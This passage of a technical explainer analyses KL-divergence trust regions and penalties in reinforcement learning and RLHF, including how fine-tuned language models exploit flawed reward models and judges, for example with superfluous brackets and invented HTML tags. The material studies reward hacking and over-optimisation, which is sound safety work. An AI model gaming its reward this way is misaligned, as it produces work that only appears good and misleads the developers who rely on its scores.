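Schulman and colleagues also replaced the limit on the maximum KL with a limit on the average KL over the states that the old policy visits. Limiting the maximum requires a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical for a large problem. They call TRPO's limit on the average a heuristic approximation.

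With a constraint on average KL, TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in a physics simulator, while a version with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to learn hopping or walking that moved forward. The version that constrains maximum KL could be run only on the cart-pole problem, where a cart balances a pole. It learned somewhat more slowly there, and "Trust Region Policy Optimization" concludes that the two constraints have similar effects. These results are reasonable evidence about typical returns but weak evidence about rare states, which have little weight in an average return.

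The average KL can be small while the maximum is large if the policies differ only in rare states. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the total KL bounds the maximum. In their counterexample, the two policies differ by 1 nat in a single context that occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The total KL is p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

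Suppose an agent spends a thousandth of its time in emergencies and always brakes in them. If an update changes its behaviour only in emergencies, a limit of 0.01 nats on the average KL divergence allows 10 nats in each emergency, as with an average over prompts. After that single update, the agent might brake in only one emergency in 22,000. Emergencies may also become more common under the new policy, and TRPO's limit doesn't account for this because it weights each state by how often the old policy visited it.

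Many systems no longer enforce a KL limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used successor to TRPO, stops rewarding a change in an action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this clipping does not define a formal trust region and that an update can go arbitrarily far beyond the range, although a more abstract theory does give the clipped objective an improvement guarantee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANO*, attribute the overshoot to the lack of a force pulling the ratio back into the range. Their method adds one, and when they raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, its performance fell by 0.9%, compared with 54.5% for PPO.

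### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a cost function alongside the reward, for instance one unit for each step a robot spends in a forbidden area. The policy's expected discounted cost must stay below a limit d. CPO maximises the surrogate for reward while keeping a surrogate for cost below d and the average KL from the previous policy below δ.

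The accompanying theorem also gives average KL a better justification than TRPO had. Achiam and colleagues show that the error of the surrogate is at most

2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · (average TV over the old policy's states)

Here ε_C is the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where that is largest in size. Pinsker's inequality applies in each state, and Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root, so the average TV is at most √(δ/2). The new policy's expected cost is therefore at most

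d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

A drastic change in a rare state still affects the bound, but now by making ε_C large rather than the KL, and the constraint does not limit ε_C. The error also scales linearly with the average TV rather than with the square of the maximum, so reducing δ by a factor of 100 makes the permitted violation only 10 times smaller.

At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted violation is 1,400 times ε_C. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Suppose ε_C is 1, meaning that in the worst state the new policy's choice raises the expected future cost by one unit, the most a single step can cost. The theorem then allows a violation of 1,400, which is 14 times the largest possible cost. The bound rules something out only if ε_C is below 0.07. With ε_C at 1, limiting the violation to one unit would require a δ of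 about five billionths of a nat.

The designer might assign a cost of 1 to a single disaster and 0 to everything else. The expected cost is then the probability of the disaster, slightly reduced by discounting, so it cannot exceed 1. Even if the new policy raised the expected cost by no more than 0.001 in any state, the permitted violation would be 1.4, which is larger than the maximum possible expected cost.

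Achiam and colleagues describe an update that subtracts a multiple of √KL from the reward objective and adds another to the cost constraint. This guarantees that the return never falls and that the costs stay within their limits. But the penalties become steep when γ is close to 1, which would make learning slow, so CPO uses the trust region instead. CPO did learn to respect its constraints in experiments on simulated robot locomotion, but the bound doesn't guarantee that result at these settings.

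*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's worst-case analysis to a stricter kind of cost constraint. The paper notes that its bound also loosens as the discount factor γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks accordingly. Like CPO's bound, this one does not account for errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

### Long answers from language models

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is roughly the square of the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter, and the factor is 10,000. A language model that reasons through a problem may produce thousands of tokens, each an action, with a single reward at the end.

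Li and colleagues work out the bounds for an answer of T tokens and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical argument bounds the surrogate's error by T(T − 1) times the largest per-token KL. With 4,096 tokens and a largest KL of 0.0001 nats, this bound is about 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

Part of this looseness comes from converting KL to TV before summing over tokens. The classical proof limits how far the distribution of unfinished texts has shifted by adding up the TV of every earlier token. Li and colleagues add up the KL with the chain rule, then apply Pinsker's inequality once to the total. Their bound on the shift grows with the square root of the number of earlier tokens, and their bound on the error grows with T^1.5 instead of T².

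Another of their bounds replaces that running total with the KL of the whole answer. This bound grows only linearly with T, as long as the whole-answer KL does not grow. Their formulas give these limits on the error when the largest per-token KL is 0.0001 nats.

| Tokens in the answer | Classical bound (T²) | KL added first (T^1.5) | Whole-answer KL fixed at 0.01 (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
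| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 133 | 20 |

At 4,096 tokens, Li and colleagues can lower the last figure from 8.2 to 4.1 if they also know the actual TV values, but a bound of 4.1 is still useless when the reward is at most 1. The T^1.5 bound is much tighter than the classical bound, but at this length it drops below 1 only if the largest per-token KL is under 0.000003 nats, which requires the policies to be almost identical.

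The two policies may differ by more than that before training has changed anything. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and differences in numerical precision change the probabilities slightly. The change can be much larger in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token through a different part. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. PPO's clipping does not reliably prevent the resulting errors. When an answer has a below-average reward, clipping leaves a large ratio unchanged, and the numerical error then produces a huge gradient.

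Their remedy, *trust region masking*, computes the KL at every token of a sampled answer and excludes the whole answer from the update if the KL at any token exceeds the limit. They report stable training on mathematical reasoning. They also argue that removing only the offending tokens would not restore the guarantee, since the two policies would differ just as much afterwards. A similar objection applies to removing whole answers, because the maximum in the theorem is over every partial text the model could produce, and the mask checks only those in the batch.

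Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replace the ratio for each token with an estimate of a divergence such as TV. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 and PPO's clipping may block any further increase, although the TV has barely changed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability to other tokens, but its ratio of 0.81 is still within the usual clipping range.

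### Drift over many updates

Even a perfectly enforced limit on each update does not limit how far the policy eventually moves, because the reference policy changes with each update. Suppose that each episode is a single choice and that the first policy makes a dangerous choice once in a million times. A faulty reward favours that choice, and each update raises its probability as much as a KL(new‖old) limit of 0.01 nats allows. The first update raises the probability to 0.16%, the second to 1.0%, the third to 2.7% and the twelfth to 50%.

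The KLs of the twelve updates add up to only 0.12 nats, but the last policy is more than 6 nats from the first. A limit of 0.12 nats measured from the original policy would have kept the probability to about 1.4%. Unlike KL, TV obeys the triangle inequality, so we can add up its limits over the updates. But each update of 0.01 nats can contribute up to 0.071, so by the fifteenth update the total passes 1, the largest value TV can take.

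For one common family of policies, something close to a triangle inequality does hold for KL. Robot controllers often draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve around a preferred action. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, prove that if the KL from the first Gaussian to the second is at most ε₁, and from the second to the third at most ε₂, then for small values the KL from the first to the third is at most about

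3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

The inequality does not depend on how many joints the robot has. For two updates of 0.01 nats each, it gives a bound of 0.08 nats. Zhang and colleagues describe using it in safe reinforcement learning to extend a robustness guarantee from one step to several.

The word "several" is accurate because each further use of the inequality at least triples the accumulated limit. The true drift can also be large. If the updates all move the centre of the bell curve in the same direction and leave its width unchanged, the total KL grows with the square of the number of updates. Two updates of 0.01 nats each then give a total of 0.04 nats, and a hundred give 100 nats.

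### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

A designer can let the policy drift as long as it stays within a safe set. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, do this by changing the divergence. They designed their method, C-TRPO, because CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

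C-TRPO adds a barrier to the average KL. Let m be the old policy's margin, meaning the cost limit minus its expected cost, and m′ the new policy's margin. With a logarithmic barrier, one of the options they give, the extra term is

β · ( m/m′ − 1 − ln(m/m′) )

where β sets the strength of the barrier. As m′ approaches zero the term becomes infinite, so no trust region of finite size reaches the cost limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use up at most 13% of the remaining margin. The next update can use at most 13% of what is left, and so on, so the margin never reaches zero however many updates follow. A policy may end up very far from where it started, but its expected cost stays below the limit.

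This exact version is provably safe if the first policy is safe, but it cannot be run because it requires the expected cost of a policy that has not yet acted. The practical algorithm uses the old policy's data to estimate the divergence, which brings back the surrogate error and sampling noise. If the policy becomes unsafe, the algorithm switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost. In experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO achieved competitive returns with smaller constraint violations than common alternatives.

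*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) constrains the network's parameters instead of a divergence between policies. It starts from a policy that is safe on its original task and computes a box of parameter values around it in which every policy is provably safe on that task. Training on a new task can then use any ordinary algorithm, such as PPO, as long as the parameters are moved back into the box after each update. Because the box is fixed, the guarantee holds after any number of updates. In two small grid worlds, agents trained this way stayed safe on the original task. A standard method that only penalises changes to important parameters did not prevent agents from forgetting their safe behaviour.

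The guarantee requires someone to label every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, so the states and actions must be finite in number and known. It also covers only *greedy* deployment, in which the agent always takes its most probable action. Both agents on the cliff path would pass this test, because each gives the inner side the highest probability in every state. If the new agent instead samples its actions from its policy, as in the original example, it still falls in 16.9% of its walks.

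## The KL penalty in fine-tuning language models on a learned reward

TRPO and CPO measure the KL divergence from a reference policy that changes with every update. Developers who fine-tune language models usually measure it from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the penalty applies to the model's total drift since fine-tuning began.

The standard way to fine-tune a language model on a learned reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people would choose. A difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The score is only a proxy reward, because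 the reward model learned people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π₀(x) be the frozen model's probability of the answer x, π(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the proxy reward. Training maximises

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Each x is a complete answer, so this is the trajectory KL. To find the best policy, define

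π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel:

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and renormalised. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the same identity as a lemma and calls the result classical.

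Only differences in reward matter, since Z absorbs any constant added to all the scores. The optimum also exaggerates those differences. If people prefer one answer to another with odds of e to 1, then at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimal policy π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer. The objective equals a constant minus β times KL(π‖π*), so maximizing it brings the policy as close as possible to this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

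On this view, the penalty helps define the goal. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or to several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. A model that always gives its highest-scoring answer loses the original model's variety and any information about its own uncertainty.

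The Bayesian reading also separates two ways in which fine-tuning can fail. The developer may choose a bad target distribution, or training may not get close enough to a good one. The target doesn't have to come from a graded reward. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest a target that gives every text with a curse zero probability and keeps the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. *THINKSAFE* uses the same kind of target, with no unsafe answers.

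However, Bayes' rule does not protect against false evidence. If the reward model wrongly gives an answer a high score, the posterior shifts towards that answer as if the score were right. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis takes the reward model as given and that language models can exploit its errors.

### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose the reference model produces a bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives bad answers a reward of 1 and all other answers 0. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a bad answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds.

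| β | Reward gap divided by β | Bad answers, q = one in a million | KL from the reference (nats) | Bad answers, q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.000015% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.0022% |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 21% | 2.4 | 0.027% |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 62% | 7.8 | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 33% |

A bounded reward is therefore not enough for safety. Bad answers remain rare if the reward gap divided by β is well below ln(1/q), which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event, but most answers are bad if it is well above. The change is abrupt. For such an event and a reward gap of 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of bad answers from one in 46 to nearly all. Doubling the scale of the rewards at a fixed β has the same effect.

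How common bad answers become also depends on the rewards that good answers earn. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers are excellent and also earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces bad answers only 0.01% of the time, because the excellent ones were 10,000 times more common in the reference model and their probability grows by the same factor. If the excellent answers earn only 0.5, bad answers make up 69% of the total. A rare failure must earn a higher reward than the good answers to become common, and optimisation against a flawed reward model tends to find such failures.

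The same arithmetic explains why this kind of training is useful. When a program checks answers to mathematical problems, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would, at the optimum for β = 0.1, solve it 96% of the time. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) analyses this case and finds that, along one idealised training path, the remaining gap to the optimum reduces to the KL between two biased coin flips, one with the optimum's accuracy as its probability of heads and the other with the current accuracy. The penalty depends only on how rare an answer was, so it is the same for a rare correct solution and an equally rare way of fooling the reward model.

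If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.1 and q = one in a million, the failure rate is therefore at most the 2.2% in the table. The KL alone would give a much weaker guarantee, because with these rewards and this β the optimum's KL could in principle be as high as 6.7 nats, which allows a failure rate of 53%.

But the 2.2% applies only to the exact optimum. By the identity above, a policy whose objective is 0.01 below the maximum is 0.1 nats from the optimum. Such a policy could give bad answers up to 11% of the time under the two-coin inequality. A shortfall of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be hard to detect in a real training run, where nobody knows the maximum.

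The cap on the ratio also depends on the environment. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that it holds for text generation, where each token leads to exactly one next state, but that the argument fails when transitions are random. Transitions can be random for an agent that calls outside tools. In that case, the optimal policy favours gambles that look good on average, and after an unlucky outcome it may favour another. A trajectory with a long run of bad luck can therefore become far more likely than its total reward would justify. Liu proves a weaker limit for random transitions. If a set of trajectories has probability p under the optimal policy, the reference policy must give it probability at least c·p^k, where c is a constant and k is an exponent above 1 that grows with the task length divided by β.

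### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In practice, nobody can compare the proxy reward with the true one throughout training, because asking people to judge millions of answers costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one had the higher gold score, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while also tracking the gold score.

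They compared two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n sampling*. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

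best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The starting model's score is zero by definition, and a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction.

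Larger reward models and more data both gave higher peaks and a slower decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, with a 6-billion-parameter model peaking at nearly the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

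Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They also consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the true reward, so the true reward would keep rising along with the proxy. Noise with heavier tails can cause a decline, as the next section describes.

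To remedy this, they suggest collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy and training a new reward model. They predict that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k, but they did not test this. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, since theirs were too weak to do so.

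### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n has an exact formula for its KL, which is rare among optimisation methods. Suppose no two answers tie. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference model's answers becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely, since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 4 the KL is 0.64 nats, with n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and with n = 60,000 it is 10.0.

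If the reference model fails once in a million answers, a policy with a KL of 5.9 nats from it can fail in up to 48% of answers. Best-of-1,000 sampling has about that KL, but it can fail only if at least one of its 1,000 samples is bad, so its failure rate is at most 0.1%. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, and this bound on the probability ratio gives a much stronger guarantee than the KL.

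Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare methods.

### What the penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early.

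*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an essay on the risks of models that predict text, concludes that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence is a form of KL regularisation. According to the essay, Korbak's formal result probably does not hold under early stopping, but such results are only suggestive of what happens in practice in any case.

This result does not weaken the guarantee, because the two-coin inequality depends on the KL of the final policy, not on how the developer kept it low. Early stopping at 2 nats and a penalty that leads to 2 nats give the same bound. The result does mean that the penalty did not steer the model towards answers on which the reward model was more accurate.

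Gao and colleagues caution that their finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO itself limits each update, which slows the growth of the KL even without an explicit penalty. A later experiment supports their caution. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions, and stopped every run early according to its win rate. A model with 3 billion parameters won 52.8% of comparisons against the reference answers with a KL penalty and 44.2% without, so in that setting the penalty gave a benefit that early stopping alone did not. Their algorithm made only one update per batch of answers, without PPO's clipping, which may be why an explicit penalty mattered more.

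### Data and the size of the KL budget

Several later studies tested how general the curves are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL, but a quadratic function of d, the square root of the KL, fitted about equally well. The evidence for over-optimisation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

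The square root in these curves can be explained by assuming that the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1 raises the mean reward by σ²/β without changing the standard deviation. The KL divergence from the reference model is then σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more than this in a simple model with normally distributed true rewards.

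They also prove a second limit, from the amount of preference data. If the data contain M comparisons, they tell us about at most 2M answers. Any other answer has average quality as far as the developer can know. The best that any method can do is to pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ · √(2 · ln N) above average. Together the two limits are

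gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With M = 300,000 and p = one in a thousand, the second limit is 6.4 nats. Spending more KL than that can't raise the guaranteed ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward model. Ten times as much data would justify only another 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling by about 17%.

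Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It is a better basis than habit for choosing a KL budget, but it predicts only average reward. With a budget of 6.4 nats, a failure that occurs in one in a million of the reference model's answers could still occur in about half of the fine-tuned model's answers.

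### Alternatives to the penalty

Critics of the penalty argue that a large KL doesn't reliably indicate a bad answer, because a policy may have moved far from the reference by improving. They try instead to correct the reward, or to train only where it is accurate.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a method for correcting the reward model. PET repeatedly uses best-of-n sampling to pick answers with the current reward model, then lowers the scores of those answers relative to ordinary ones. The reward model must still predict the human comparisons in the data, so answers keep high scores only where the data support them. When summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling won 32.0% of comparisons against human summaries with an ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also used PPO to train a policy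 on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty, and it performed well despite ending up far from the reference policy.

The theoretical guarantee for PET compares it only with policies that the data cover, meaning policies whose answers resemble those that people have compared. This is still a condition on distance, but from the data rather than the starting model. The result shows that a high KL doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy, but it doesn't bound the probability of any particular failure.

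Ackermann and colleagues try to keep training in regions where the reward model is accurate, without changing the reward model itself. They suspect that many of its errors are sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer, such as odd formatting, produces a large jump in the score. A policy at such a peak has a large gradient, so they penalise the squared size of the gradient, a technique called *gradient regularisation*. Their supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for text. They also warn that the method could make matters worse if the reward model has broad, flat regions of mistaken high scores.

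Tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show when a KL penalty helps. A fixed rule checked the answer and its format in half of the runs, and a small language model judged the answer in the other half. The figures are the share of test problems solved.

| Training method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
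| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule determined the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger one. When a judge determined the reward, the larger model solved almost no problems by the end of training without regularisation, and the penalty prevented that collapse. The smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

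This pattern fits what developers of reasoning models do. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit and where a new skill may require a large change in behaviour. The team behind Kimi kept it to keep training stable. A rule-based reward can still encourage the wrong emphasis. On MATH, a harder collection of problems, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% after 250 steps of training without regularisation to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly.

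As a compromise, the penalty can be applied only where the reward looks unreliable, as *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does for image generators. In one of its examples, ordinary training raised a reward for legible text by producing noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The method compares each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models, and penalises only images that the training reward ranks suspiciously high by comparison. In the paper's experiments, penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent this kind of failure. The method depends on the other reward models not sharing the training reward's error.

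Others keep a penalty but replace KL with another measure of distance, such as chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL when a probability ratio is large.

### Resetting the reference

Another option is to keep the penalty and periodically replace the frozen reference with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested such *reference resets* on the Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. A 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth lost half a point.

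Resetting the reference policy after each round of training weakens the guarantee. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the optimum after i rounds equals the optimum of a single round with β/i. In the one-in-a-million failure example, a first round at β = 0.1 leads to bad answers 2.2% of the time. After one reset and a second round at the same β, 99.8% of answers are bad. The second round looks no more dangerous than the first, because the penalty now compares the policy with one that already fails in one answer out of 46.

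The lower effective β does not fully explain the benefit of resets, because none of the fixed values of β that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched them. They attribute the difference to continuing training after the reward had stopped rising. The gradients then shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers, which gave the next round a better starting point. This is evidence that resets can improve average quality, but a developer who needs a limit on rare failures must still measure the KL from the original model.

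### Forgetting

Apart from concerns about the reward model, another reason to stay close to the starting model is that training on a new task can erode abilities the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning with models that learned it from examples. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning models had forgotten less. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original model. Training on someone else's examples can move the model much further from where it started.

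The observed link between KL and forgetting supports keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original, though not necessarily using a penalty to do so. If reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point anyway, a developer may be able to drop the penalty and lose little. The link is also empirical, not a theorem. A model could match the original exactly on every prompt of the new task and still behave quite differently on other prompts, where nobody measured the KL.

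### Estimating the KL from samples

A developer who uses a penalty or a budget has to calculate the KL during training. Calculating it exactly for a whole answer would require summing over all possible texts. Programs instead sample answers from the current policy and average some function of each answer's probabilities under the current and reference policies. Three functions are common, each written in terms of ρ = π₀(x)/π(x), the reference probability divided by the current one.

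At a single step on the cliff, the new policy takes the rim with probability 0.3 and the reference policy does so with probability 0.1. The true KL is 0.154 nats, and its gradient, the rate at which it grows as the new policy's probability of taking the rim increases, is 1.35.

| Function of each sample | Average value | Standard deviation | Average gradient if used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln ρ | 0.154 | 0.62 | 0 |
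| ½ · (ln ρ)² | 0.203 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | 0.154 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The first function follows directly from the definition of the KL divergence. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single sample. The second gives the wrong value. The third is correct on average, like the first, but it is never negative and is much less noisy, so it looks like the best choice.

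These functions rank differently when a program uses them as a loss and differentiates them. A change in the policy affects the average in two ways: it changes the function's value for each sample, and it changes which samples the policy produces. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it captures only the first effect. For −ln ρ, the first effect averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For ρ − 1 − ln ρ, the first effect is 0.95 and the missing second effect is 0.40. Differentiating ½ · (ln ρ)² gives the correct gradient, even though its average is not the KL divergence.

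The 0.95 is the gradient of a different quantity, KL(reference‖new). The original version of GRPO, a method widely used to train reasoning models, put the third function directly into its loss and so in effect penalised the other direction of the KL. The difference is largest for behaviour that the reference almost never shows. If the reference takes the rim once in a million times and the new policy takes it 30% of the time, the correct gradient is 13.0, but the third function gives 1.4. A designer would want the penalty in just this situation, and its pull back towards the reference is about nine times too weak.

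A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) from the reward of each sampled answer and treating the result as a fixed number. The ordinary reinforcement-learning update then accounts for the change in the samples and is correct on average. Zhang addresses a related difficulty in a method whose gradient multiplies a KL by another random quantity, and proves that the gradient remains correct on average if the program estimates the KL from independent samples.

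To save memory, some programs store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens and merge the rest into one outcome. Merging can only lower the computed KL, by the data-processing inequality. Zhang shows that the shortfall is exactly the divergence among the merged tokens, which are likely to include any rare and dangerous token.

Even with the right formula, a KL estimate computed from samples can similarly miss a large increase in a rare failure. Suppose training has raised the rate of a failure from one in a million to one in a thousand. A batch of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and the estimate from such a batch shows almost no sign of the thousandfold increase.

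## When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true reward stays where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A KL penalty therefore does not guarantee the limit developers hope for on how much a model can gain from such errors.

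Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error. The effect of optimisation depends mostly on how often X is very large.

### Heavy and light tails

Let F(t) be the probability that a random quantity exceeds t. Its distribution is *heavy-tailed* if F(t) shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, meaning that e^(st) · F(t) grows without limit for every s > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, where F(t) falls like t⁻² or another negative power of t, are heavy-tailed.

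Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value above 10 less than once in 10²³ draws. If the probability of exceeding t is instead t⁻², a value above 10 occurs once in 100 draws on average.

Strictly speaking, no language model with a maximum answer length has heavy-tailed rewards, because it can produce only finitely many texts and their scores therefore have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that in practice it matters whether the scores get large enough, and follow a heavy-tailed curve closely enough, within their finite range.

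### How the KL can vanish

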